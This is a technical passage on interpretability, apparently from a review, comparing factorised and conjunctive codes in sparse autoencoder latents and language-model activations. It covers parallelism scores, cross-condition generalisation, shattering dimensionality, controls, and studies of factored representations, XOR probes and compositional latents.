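The parallelism score (PS) compares coding directions without training a classifier. Pair each condition on one side of a dichotomy with a condition on the other, for example the large red triangle with the large blue triangle. If $f(c)$ is the average code for condition $c$, pair $i$ has the coding direction

$$v_i = \frac{f(c_i^+) - f(c_i^-)}{\lVert f(c_i^+) - f(c_i^-) \rVert}.$$

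Eight conditions give four such directions and six cosines between them. The score is the average of these cosines for the best pairing $P$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \max_{P}\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j .$$

Bernardi and colleagues tried all 24 pairings to avoid assuming which one was natural.

The idea is the same as in word-vector arithmetic. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) gives an example from a vision transformer, where "pink ball" minus "ball" points in roughly the same direction as "pink elephant" minus "elephant".

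For an SAE, each coding direction consists of the changes in every latent between red and blue. Parallelism measures whether the latents that prefer red among triangles also prefer it among squares. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) describes a similar comparison for single neurons. Colours signalled the context to the animals, with blue and green in one set of stimuli and pink and khaki in the other. Early in learning, a neuron's preference between contexts in one set did not carry over to the other (the correlation was −0.15 and not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set of colours also worked on the other.

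Parallel directions don't guarantee a high CCGP. Suppose red and blue triangles sit at $+1$ and $-1$ along the colour direction, and changing a triangle into a square moves it by $+1.5$ in that direction. The squares then sit at $2.5$ and $0.5$. The colour directions for triangles and squares are parallel, but a classifier trained on triangles puts its boundary at $0$ and labels every square red. Bernardi and colleagues give two reasons why parallelism and CCGP can disagree. The directions for different properties may not be at right angles, as in this example, or the test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions.

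### Eight objects in three codes

In a simple example, objects are red or blue, triangular or square, and large or small, and every active latent fires at strength 1 without noise. A factorised code has six latents, one for each property value, and puts the eight kinds of object at the corners of a cube. A partly bound code also has six, one for each of the four combinations of colour and shape and one for each size. A fully conjunctive code has eight, one for each kind of object.

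| | Factorised | Colour and shape bound | One latent per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced dichotomies separated | 7 of 35 | 16 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Mean accuracy of the best classifiers | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Colour CCGP, trained on triangles and tested on squares | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour CCGP, trained on large objects and tested on small | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Colour CCGP, one condition per side held out | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
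| Parallelism score for colour | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

On the cube, a plane can separate seven of the 35 dichotomies, namely the three properties and four majority rules such as "at least two of red, triangular and large". With one latent per condition, a classifier can give each object any score, so it can separate all 35.

In the partly bound code, the classifier can give each combination of colour and shape any score, but it must add the same amount for "large" to every combination. It therefore fails only on dichotomies where size must raise the score for one combination and lower it for another, and it succeeds on the other sixteen.

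With one latent per condition, the latents for the held-out objects never fire during training, so a standard linear classifier gives them no weight. It then gives a held-out red object and a held-out blue one the same score and labels them the same colour, so exactly one of the two labels is right and accuracy is at chance.

In the partly bound code, the same thing happens to colour when the shape changes but not when the size changes, because the "red triangle" latent learned from large triangles also fires on small ones. Size generalises perfectly across colour and shape. Testing every property against changes in every other property therefore shows which properties the code binds together.

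But holding out one condition per side, as Bernardi and colleagues did, would miss this binding. If the small red square is left out, the large red square is still in the training set and activates the same "red square" latent, so CCGP is perfect for all three properties. For SAEs, the more informative test trains on one value of a property that may be bound to the one being tested, then tests on another value. The parallelism score detects the binding, because only two of the six pairs of colour directions match.

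SD measured as the share of dichotomies that a linear classifier can separate rises from 20% for the factorised code to 46% and then 100%. Measured as mean accuracy, it rises only from 0.89 to 1.00, because the classifier still gets six or seven of the cube's eight corners right on dichotomies it can't separate.

Mean accuracy also depends heavily on noise. Bernardi and colleagues measured an SD of 0.70 to 0.75 in the three brain areas they recorded before the picture appeared, compared with 0.89 for the noise-free cube. To interpret these figures, they simulated noisy cuboids with sides chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP for context, reward and action. SD was higher in the brain than in any of the simulated cuboids, so the neurons did not have a perfectly factorised code. An SAE's SD is equally hard to interpret without such a baseline.

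### Measuring before, inside and after the autoencoder

No published study seems to have computed both SD and CCGP on SAE latents, so how these latents would score is unknown. The closest study, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), measures CCGP, parallelism and decoding accuracy on the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models, but not on SAE latents.

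The latents could score poorly because the model already stores colour differently for different shapes. The same measures should therefore be computed on the activation $x$, the code $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, since only the change from activation to code is due to the SAE.

The reconstruction has a fixed relation to the code because the decoder is linear. A classifier with weights $v$ and constant $c$ on the reconstruction gives the score

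$$v \cdot \hat{x} + c = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} v)\cdot z + (v \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + c).$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the code, so every dichotomy that is separable in the reconstruction is also separable in the code. Some dichotomies may be separable only in the code. For example, if the activations form a cube and the SAE reconstructs them exactly using one latent per condition, 7 dichotomies are separable in both the activations and the reconstruction, while 35 are separable in the code.

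CCGP does not follow the same rule. For example, four latents could represent colour–shape pairs, with decoder direction $(r+t)/\sqrt2$ for "red triangle" and similar sums for the others. In the reconstruction, a classifier trained on triangles learns the direction $r - b$, from blue to red, which also works on squares. The formula above converts that direction into positive weights for both "red" latents and negative weights for both "blue" ones, so a general colour classifier exists in the code. But a classifier trained only on the code for triangles won't learn it, because the latents for squares never fire during training. The missing information is in the decoder, where the directions for "red triangle" and "red square" share the component $r$.

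A low CCGP in the code therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the colour. Comparing all three points distinguishes the main possibilities:

| CCGP in the activation | In the code | In the reconstruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | No binding strong enough to affect the classifier |
| High | Low | High | The SAE uses different latents for different combinations, but their decoder directions share the property |
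| High | Low | Low | The SAE has lost some of the property, or distorted it |
| Low | Low | Low | The model itself may bind the properties |

The test set should contain all combinations equally often, with many different prompts for each and measurements taken at comparable tokens. The training text won't be balanced in this way, so some pairs of properties will occur together more often than others. By the earlier arithmetic, a latent for a pair of features reduces the L1 penalty more when the two features occur together more often. If the penalty causes the binding, CCGP should be lowest for properties that often occur together in the training text and higher for those that rarely do. A researcher could check this across many pairs of properties in a single SAE.

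SD may be less useful here because the activations can already have the maximum SD before the SAE is applied. Eight points need only seven dimensions for every dichotomy to be separable, and a residual stream has hundreds or thousands. If there is little noise, a slight nonlinear distortion of otherwise factorised activations is enough to make every dichotomy separable. Bernardi and colleagues found something similar in a small network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Only these two trained properties had a CCGP significantly above chance, but the network's SD was 0.96. Adding a fourth binary property makes the test harder, since there are then 16 conditions and 6,435 balanced dichotomies. Testing a random sample of those dichotomies would be enough.

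### Width, nonlinearity and sparsity

Even if SD rises from activation to code, sparsity pressure may not be the reason, because an untrained network that expands the activation and applies a ReLU can also raise SD. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that on several other evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones.

The first control is therefore a random ReLU expansion with the same number of units as the SAE. Its thresholds should be set so that the same number of units are active on each input as in the SAE, because sparse random units can look conjunctive without any training. Any random direction in the space of the cube points more towards one corner than towards the others. A unit with that direction and a high enough threshold fires only at that corner, as a latent for "large red triangle" would. Training accounts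 only for the difference between the SAE's scores and those of the random expansion.

Another control is a dense autoencoder of the same width, trained to reconstruct the same activations without a sparsity penalty. If it binds properties as strongly as the SAE, the sparsity penalty probably doesn't cause the binding. A dense autoencoder has many equally good solutions, so the comparison needs several training runs.

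The most direct test of sparsity pressure varies L0 while keeping the width and training data fixed. If the pressure favours conjunctive latents, lowering L0 should reduce CCGP in the code. A fall in CCGP alone would be ambiguous, because very low L0 also makes the reconstruction worse and, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, causes hedging. A fall in the code's CCGP would point to conjunctive latents if the reconstruction still generalised well.

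Wide dictionaries also make overfitting easy. With 16,000 latents and a few hundred prompts, a classifier can often separate the training prompts however they are labelled. SD is meaningful only when measured on new prompts, preferably ones worded differently from the training prompts.

### What the population scores miss

A code can score perfectly on both SD and CCGP. Suppose a dictionary for the eight objects in the example has both the six factorised latents and the eight conjunctive ones, all firing at strength 1 when they apply. The conjunctive latents make all 35 dichotomies separable. A colour classifier trained on triangles weights the "red" latent twice as heavily as each "red triangle" latent, because "red" fires on twice as many of the training conditions. "Red" still fires on squares, so CCGP is perfect. Bernardi and colleagues found a less extreme version in the brain, where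 several properties had a high CCGP and SD was higher than a factorised code would allow.

High scores on both measures therefore don't rule out conjunctive latents. In this mixed dictionary, the parallelism score for colour is 0.5, which does indicate a problem, but the score depends on how the latents are scaled. Neuroscientists often rescale each neuron to have the same variance, as Bernardi and colleagues did. Rescaling the latents this way amplifies the conjunctive ones, since they fire less often, and lowers the score to 0.30 without any change to the SAE. Reporting both scalings makes results easier to interpret.

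The measures also don't depend on which latent carries which property. As Bernardi and colleagues note, rotating all the points doesn't change CCGP with a linear classifier. It doesn't change SD or parallelism either. A dictionary can therefore pass all three tests even if every latent is a weighted mixture of colour and shape. For the same reason, the tests wouldn't detect mild hedging.

Finding out what individual latents do requires testing them one at a time. For *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025), researchers used regression to do this with neurons. They first predicted each neuron's firing rate from two variables separately, then added an interaction term for the pair and checked whether it improved the fit. This distinguished neurons that respond to one variable from those with linear or nonlinear mixed selectivity. For a latent with average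 activation $a$ in each condition, the interaction is

$$I = (a_{\text{red triangle}} - a_{\text{blue triangle}}) - (a_{\text{red square}} - a_{\text{blue square}}).$$

A factorised "red" latent gives $1 - 1 = 0$, and a "red triangle" latent that fires at strength 1 gives $1 - 0 = 1$. The hedged latent described earlier also gives 0, but its response to the second feature alone shows that it mixes the two features.

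Two shapes are too few for this test to identify absorption. If the shapes are squares and triangles, a "red" latent that doesn't fire on red triangles fires only on red squares, as a conjunctive latent for red squares would. With ten shapes the two are easy to tell apart, because the latent affected by absorption fires on nine of the red shapes and the conjunctive latent fires on one.

The size of the interaction matters more than its statistical significance, because nonlinear units easily produce small interactions. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) reports simulations of a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Of the reservoir's 1,000 units, 99.9% showed a significant interaction between the animal's choice and the phase of the task. A researcher would therefore need to show that the interactions in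 the SAE are larger than those in the random expansion.

### Properties that cannot be crossed

All these tests assume that every combination of properties can occur, but nested properties such as "dog" and "labrador" can't occur in every combination. A "labrador" classifier trained on dogs can't be tested on other animals, because none of them are labradors.

A researcher can instead leave out one subtype at a time. For example, a classifier is trained to distinguish dogs from other animals without any labradors in the training data, then tested on labradors. If the dictionary has a general "dog" latent that fires on every breed, the classifier should succeed. With feature absorption, the "labrador" latent fires instead, and the classifier will probably miss the labradors because it gives that latent no weight. A similar test for first letters would train the classifier for S without "short"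 and its variants, then test it on those words.

The activation is again the baseline, because the model itself might represent a breed unusually. The score for the held-out breed needs to be separate from the score for other animals, because a classifier that misses every labrador but correctly rejects every cat has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, even though all its errors are on labradors. Repeating the test for every breed would show whether absorption affects only a few common subtypes or most of the category.

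## Is the residual stream itself factorised?

A "red triangle" latent in an SAE may accurately reflect the model, because the model may store that combination as something more than "red" plus "triangle". Measurements on the activations alone can help show whether it does. The results differ between properties, and the clearest come from small models trained on data that researchers designed.

### Ten dimensions or 242

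In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five random processes, or factors, each of which emits one symbol at every step. Three of the factors have three possible symbols and two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination is a single token, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The transformer receives only the token's number, so nothing in its input shows that two tokens share a symbol.

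Each factor also has a hidden state that affects its later symbols. To predict well, the model has to estimate these states from the tokens so far. For a factor with three hidden states, the estimate consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. Two of the factors have a quantum bit as their hidden state, but their estimates also need only two numbers. A factored representation, which corresponds to a factorised code, keeps the five estimates separate and needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation, which corresponds to a conjunctive code, covers all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of hidden states and needs 242.

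Keeping the estimates apart can lose information. Suppose two factors have two states each, and every state has probability one half. If the factors are independent, each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. But the same halves also fit a case in which the two states always match, and a model that stored only the separate estimates couldn't tell these cases apart. Shai and colleagues prove that the factored representation loses nothing if the estimates start out independent and each token updates every factor separately. In that case the matrix with which token $x$ updates the joint estimate is a tensor product of one matrix per factor:

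$$T^{(x)} = \bigotimes_{n=1}^{5} T_n^{(x)} .$$

The first experiment used transformers trained on fully independent factors. A linear regression on the residual stream recovered the estimates for all five factors, but it could have done so from either a factored or a joint representation. The two differ in how many dimensions they should need to account for 95% of the variance. A factored representation should need 10, and a joint one 135, because many of its 242 dimensions vary very little. The model needed about 100 before training and settled at 11. Its residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, so the more important result is that models with up to 480 dimensions also learned the factored one.

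Shai and colleagues tested whether the factors occupied separate parts of the space by varying one factor's symbols at a time and holding the others fixed. The five factors needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation begins in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The trained embeddings used about 12 dimensions, which is the number needed to give each factor its own subspace, with two dimensions for each factor that has three symbols and three for each factor that has four.

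In the next experiment, the factors formed a chain, with each factor's behaviour depending on the symbols of the factors before it. Their states were now correlated, but each token still updated them separately, so the theory again predicted 10 dimensions, and the trained model used 10. Correlation alone therefore doesn't make a transformer represent properties jointly, although it was enough to make SAEs mix features in several of the toy experiments.

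In the last experiment, a random token replaced the real one with probability $\varepsilon$, and nothing marked the replacement. If a token contains a very unlikely symbol from one factor, it is probably a replacement, so its other four symbols should also count for less. The best estimates for the five factors therefore depend on each other, and only a joint representation can hold them exactly. At every noise level up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the transformers' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 when $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 or below. With more noise, they later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved, though even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the final representation looked more like the factored one than the joint one.

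Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. The early collapse may have a simpler cause, since the separate estimates capture much of what is predictable and gradient descent often learns the largest effects first. The output layer may also encourage factoring. When factors are independent, a token's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols, and the output layer computes its scores as linear sums, so separate subspaces are almost exactly what it needs. This advantage may be weaker in a language model, because the next word in a text is not made up of five independent symbols. Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under more pressure to factor, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, but they tested only small models on synthetic sequences.

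An SAE trained on a factorised residual stream might still learn combinations of factors. All five factors are active at every token, and the sparsity penalty favours combinations most under that condition. Shai and colleagues did not train SAEs on these models. Training them would be a good test because the activations are known to be factorised, so any binding would have to come from the SAE.

### Objects and positions

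Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, ran a version of the cross-condition test on another small transformer. Its inputs were square boards of tokens, each with a uniform background and one or more objects. An object was a fixed arrangement of tokens. The network had to fill in masked tokens. The same token could occur in several objects, so the network needed to work out which object a masked token belonged to and its position in that object.

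Ferry and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the object from tokens at every position except one, and it was always right when tested on the remaining position. A classifier for position was right more than 80% of the time on objects it had not been trained on. Each test withholds an entire value of the other property, which makes it more informative about binding. The architecture may have helped, since it supplied each token's board position separately at every layer instead of adding it to the residual stream.

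They also checked whether the network used these representations. They took two boards that were identical except that one had object A and the other had object B, masked the same position on both, and exchanged the part of the activation that distinguished the two objects. The network then filled in B's token on A's board. Exchanging 10 to 20 well-chosen units out of 64 was enough, compared with about 40 units chosen at random. After rotating the axes to fit the objects, they often needed to exchange only one direction. The swap also worked when they replaced B's activation with an average over many of B's tokens, so it was not just copying the right answer across.

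Some boards contained composite objects, each a combination of four smaller ones. The network represented a composite as a unit only when its training included boards with an entire part hidden, because it had to recognise the composite to reconstruct that part. When the masking was scattered and left enough of each part visible, linear probes couldn't find the composite.

### Hidden context in Llama and Qwen

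The best evidence on language models comes from Zeng and Wang, who made a text version of a task much like the one Bernardi's monkeys performed. Four nonsense words, such as "baf", replace the pictures, and the model answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A hidden context switches every 15 to 32 trials, which reverses all the correct answers. After a switch, a participant who learns each word separately has to make four mistakes, but a participant who infers the context has to make only one.

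Zeng and Wang tested eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after its initial mistake. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, and larger models met it more often. The comparison below is between these sessions and those where the model learned the words but didn't infer the switch.

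As with the monkeys, context, response and reward give eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies. Each word has one correct response and reward in each context, so each condition is also a pairing of one word with one context. This let Zeng and Wang run a second test, in which they trained the classifier to tell the contexts apart on some words and tested it on others. The table gives the scores for context, first without inference and then with it.

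| Measurement | Ordinary decoding | CCGP | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word appears | 0.895 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.911 | 0.598 → 0.702 |
| After the word, one condition per side held out | 0.728 → 0.861 | 0.576 → 0.666 | 0.468 → 0.549 |
| After the word, tested on other words | 0.788 → 0.862 | 0.754 → 0.850 | 0.407 → 0.495 |
| The same test, higher layers only | 0.843 → 0.922 | 0.814 → 0.916 | 0.451 → 0.534 |

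On every measure, context generalised better in the sessions with inference. The low CCGP in the second row may partly reflect which conditions are held out in that test. In 12 of its 16 splits, the two held-out conditions involve different words, and each of these words appears in training only with the opposite context. This pushes any classifier that relies even partly on the words towards the wrong answer. Testing on other words avoids this problem, and the gap between decoding and CCGP in sessions with inference then falls from 0.034 to 0.012. In those sessions, nearly all the context information that a linear classifier could find also applied to new words.

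The models represented word identity equally well with or without inference, with decoding accuracy and CCGP both about 0.99 at every depth. They represented context more clearly in the higher layers, where sessions with and without inference also differed most. In the lower layers, average accuracy for context on the eight-condition test was below chance in both groups, so the higher score with inference there is hard to interpret.

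These models separated context from word identity but did not separate every property. With inference, the response became easier to decode but its directions became less parallel, and the reward's CCGP and parallelism both fell.

The gains for context remained when Zeng and Wang equalised the overall size of the activations, and when they removed the dimensions that responded most strongly to context, response or reward. Removing the subspaces for word, response and reward partly restored the context scores measured after the word appeared, but removing random subspaces of the same size did not. This suggests that the context code is still present at that stage but mixed with the details of the current trial.

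Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for some of the difference, because larger models inferred the switch more often and tended to have better context scores, and the significance test shuffled sessions from all the models together. But size can't explain why, even within sessions that showed inference, the context geometry, especially parallelism, was weaker on trials where the model made a mistake.

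Two training experiments also avoid this problem by comparing models with their own earlier versions. In one, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions of the task. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1% on words that had not appeared in training. CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training objective had no geometric term. Decoding accuracy rose more than CCGP, from 0.750 to 0.869, so much of the improvement was in how accurately context could be decoded, not only in how well it generalised.

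In the other experiment, they trained the geometry and left out the prediction task. For each of the three variables $v$, they computed the four difference vectors $d^v_i$ between its two values, one for each setting of the other variables, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(d^v_i, d^v_j)\big),$$

which is lowest when the four vectors for each variable are parallel. Sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the loss to the higher layers raised accuracy by 0.21, while applying it to the lower layers raised it by only 0.05, which was not significant.

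This is evidence that the geometry helps the model infer the context, but the loss also groups the activations by their true context, which gives the model information it normally has to infer. Zeng and Wang report no control with shuffled labels, or with a different loss that uses the same labels, so the labels may account for some of the gain.

### Combinations that a probe can find

In other experiments, language models represented combinations of features that had no obvious purpose. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks set out to refute a claim that models make such combinations readable, but ended up supporting it. The XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them is present. For "red" and "triangle", it groups the red square with the blue triangle, and the red triangle with the blue square. A linear readout of a factorised code can't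 make this division and gets at most three of the four objects right.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half began with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and half contained "not". He trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final full stop. On held-out statements, they classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. When he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than the 75% achievable without any interaction between the two features. The effect therefore comes from the trained weights, though it is hard to see what use a model would have for this XOR.

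The result did not appear in every test. One commenter tried "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews on another model. Probes for each property were more than 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR were at most 75% accurate. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, other commenters' XOR probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Another reply to the post suggests that the model may just compute each property slightly differently when the other is present, without computing XORs at all. For example, if the same attention head helps write both properties into the residual stream, it may contribute less to each when both are present. A small but consistent difference of this kind is enough for a probe to detect the XOR.

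A short calculation shows how small it can be. Let $a$ and $b$ be two properties, each $+1$ when present and $-1$ when absent, and suppose the activation is

$$x = a\,u + b\,v + s\,ab\,w ,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $s$ is the strength of the interaction. The product $ab$ is $-1$ when exactly one property is present and $+1$ otherwise, so the XOR can be read along $w$ for any $s$ above zero, as long as there is less noise in that direction than signal. Now train a probe for $a$ using only inputs without $b$. It learns the direction $u - s\,w$, and on inputs with $b$ its score is $a(1 - s^2)$. The probe is right whenever $s$ is below 1.

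| Strength of the interaction, $s$ | Balanced dichotomies separated | CCGP for $a$ | Parallelism for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

A weak interaction thus raises shattering dimensionality to its maximum and leaves cross-condition generalisation perfect. Readable XORs would prevent probes from generalising at all, as Marks had worried, only if the XORs were as strong as the properties they combine. In his data the XOR was much weaker: "not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third largest directions of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

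His probes for whether a statement was true fit this account. A probe trained on statements by "Alice" worked well on statements by "Bob", but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. In this model, truth was close to factorised from speaker but not from negation. This difference makes sense because "not" reverses the truth of a statement. Whether "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true is the XOR of whether Oslo is in Venezuela and whether the statement contains "not", so a model has to compute this combination to judge such statements correctly.

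For an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not", a probe's ability to read the combination is much weaker evidence that the model uses it. One commenter proposed that early layers compute many combinations in case a later layer needs one, while others thought that most were side effects. Probing can't distinguish these explanations, because a probe has its own weights and doesn't show what the next layer reads. In the last stages of Ferry's network, probes could still identify the composite object, but swapping that part of the activation had little or no effect on the output. A similar swap along the XOR direction would test whether a language model uses that direction.

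A weak interaction also doesn't justify a conjunctive latent in an SAE. Suppose two features each have length 1, and the activation gains an extra component of length 0.1 when both are present. Ignoring this component adds about 0.01 to the SAE's squared error. By the earlier arithmetic for $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 even without an interaction. An SAE could therefore learn the latent mostly because it reduces the penalty, and a researcher who then found a readable XOR in the activations might wrongly conclude that the latent was faithful to the model.

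### Days on a circle

Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with the months, so these properties don't fit the choice between separate directions and combinations. Researchers found the circles by grouping similar SAE decoder directions and looking at what each group reconstructed together. They then moved activations around the circle while a model answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Its answers changed as predicted, so the model uses the circle for this kind of arithmetic.

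When the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, the two coordinates of a point can't vary independently. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Calling the circle a combination of two features would therefore be misleading, and so would calling each day a separate feature, because that leaves out the order of the days. Similarly, each factor in the experiments by Shai and colleagues occupies a plane, where nearby points represent similar predictions.

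The definition of a factorised code therefore has to include subspaces as well as single directions. The day of the week can be factorised from the language of the text if the circle representing the days has the same position and orientation in English and French, even though the circle can't be divided into smaller features. An SAE would probably represent the circle with one latent per day, since the seven days lie in different directions from its centre. Those latents would not be conjunctive, and it would still make sense to test whether they stay the same across languages.

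The arithmetic itself does require a combination. The day reached from Monday by going forward two days depends on both the starting day and the number of days. On a circle, adding two angles means multiplying their coordinates, as in

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

and no linear map of the separate coordinates can produce these products. Somewhere between the question and the answer, the model has to let the two inputs interact. Its activations could well be factorised in an early layer and contain genuine combinations in a later one, so a baseline for an SAE has to come from the same layer as the SAE.

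### Whether activations are enough

A more general objection applies to every method that uses only activations, including SAEs, probes and the geometric measures. Activations contain a lot of structure that comes from the data, and the later layers may not use much of it. A method that describes this structure efficiently may therefore find units that the model doesn't use in its computation, as in the network that draws animals from their separate measurements.

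Suppose two models produce the same activations for coloured shapes, $r + t$ for a red triangle and so on. In one model, the next layer has a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot x)$ and another that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t \cdot x)$, so it uses colour and shape separately. In the other, the next layer has a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot x + t \cdot x - 1)$, which responds only to red triangles. An SAE trained in the same way on either model's activations would learn the same dictionary, so it can't match the units of computation in both models. CCGP would also be perfect in both cases.

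One reply is that real activations aren't arbitrary, because training shaped them together with the layers that read them. Their structure is therefore evidence about those layers. The transformers in the five-factor experiments had room for a joint representation but learned separate subspaces, which is hard to explain if the later layers didn't use the separation. The reply to the drawing-network example also applies here, because variables that are dense within one task can be sparse across all tasks.

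These replies make it reasonable to start from activations, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the example with two models. To resolve it, researchers need to know how the next layer uses the activations, which they can learn from the weights or from an intervention. For example, they could swap the colour part of the activation between a red triangle and a blue one, then do the same with squares. Both swaps would change what the next layer computes in the model that uses colour separately, but only the triangle swap would in the model with the single neuron.

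## Do latents keep their meaning when another property changes?

Several studies have tried a simpler version of the tests described earlier, changing one property of the input and checking whether the latents for another property keep firing. The results vary widely. Most of the latents active on a Serbian sentence stay active when the alphabet changes, but adding one adjective to a noun can switch off half the latents that were active on it. Several of the studies test only the latents and not the activations, so it is often unclear how much of the change comes from the SAE.

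### Latents that should add up

If a dictionary is factorised, the latents active on "yellow shovel" should be those for "yellow" and those for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first on synthetic data and then on language models.

Their synthetic activations had 50 dimensions and up to 100 features along nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature was present on 20% of inputs, independently of the others, and always had strength 1. Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs of many widths on these activations, with an L1 penalty. They then gave each SAE feature $i$ alone, feature $j$ alone and both together, and recorded the sets of active latents, $S_i$, $S_j$ and $S_{ij}$. If latents simply add up, $S_{ij}$ equals the union $U = S_i \cup S_j$. Two scores measure departures from this:

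$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|S_{ij}|} .$$

Recall falls when expected latents go silent, and precision falls when unexpected ones appear. For two features with one latent each, the possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| When both features are present | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1 | 1 |
| One of the two goes silent | 0.5 | 1 |
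| Both fire, and so does a latent for the pair | 1 | 0.67 |
| Only a latent for the pair fires | 0 | 0 |

Most average scores were between 0.8 and 1. Wide SAEs scored highest, and narrow SAEs trained on only ten features scored lowest. In those narrow SAEs, precision stayed close to 1 while recall fell, so some latents stopped activating but few new ones started. Bolik and colleagues suspect hedging is the cause, since a latent that mixes several features can drop below its threshold when another feature appears.

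The pattern held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features. SAEs with far fewer latents than features failed, and scores rose sharply once the number of latents was comparable to the number of features. In a third version, the feature directions came from the decoder of an SAE trained on a real language model. Scores dipped at a width of about 200 and recovered in wider SAEs.

Wide SAEs can therefore represent a combination of independent features by adding up their separate latents. But this test used only independent features, and a single latent for a pair reduces the number of active latents most when the two features often occur together. The averages could also hide a few conjunctive latents. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if an SAE used a single latent for one pair and handled the rest perfectly, each score would fall by only about 0.02. Finally, the test compares the SAE only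 with itself and doesn't check its latents against the true features. Bolik and colleagues point out that a very narrow SAE can score well because many different inputs activate the same few latents.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

For the test on language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences of phrases. Each sequence begins with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", and adds up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They looked only at the tokens of the noun. If $F(t_0)$ is the set of latents active there in the bare phrase and $F(t_k)$ is the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

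$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|} .$$

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so this share should be low if the dictionary is factorised, but it was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, the share lost grew with depth and levelled off at around half in the later layers. With five adjectives, it was roughly 20 percentage points higher than with one. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

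The GPT-2 SAEs were TopK SAEs, which limit how many latents can be active at once. Each latent that "yellow" adds must displace another, so the disappearance of a latent is weak evidence about whether latents keep their meaning. The Gemma SAEs have no such limit, and they also lost latents when "yellow" was added.

Nobody checked whether the lost latents were related to shovels. The noun directly follows the article in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off in the second phrase, even in a factorised code. This may partly explain why the first adjective usually caused the largest loss and later ones removed fewer of the remaining latents. Bolik and colleagues make the related suggestion that the model treats nouns with and without descriptions as different situations.

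The model might also have changed its own representation of the noun. Bolik and colleagues kept the adjective in place and looked for the lost latents in earlier layers by applying the same SAE to the residual stream. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model had been active in earlier layers, mostly on the noun. The model may therefore have represented those properties and then stopped, in which case the latents were correctly inactive. But an SAE trained on one layer is unreliable on another. For example, some latents in Dorrell's SAE for GPT-2 small became nested when he applied it to other layers.

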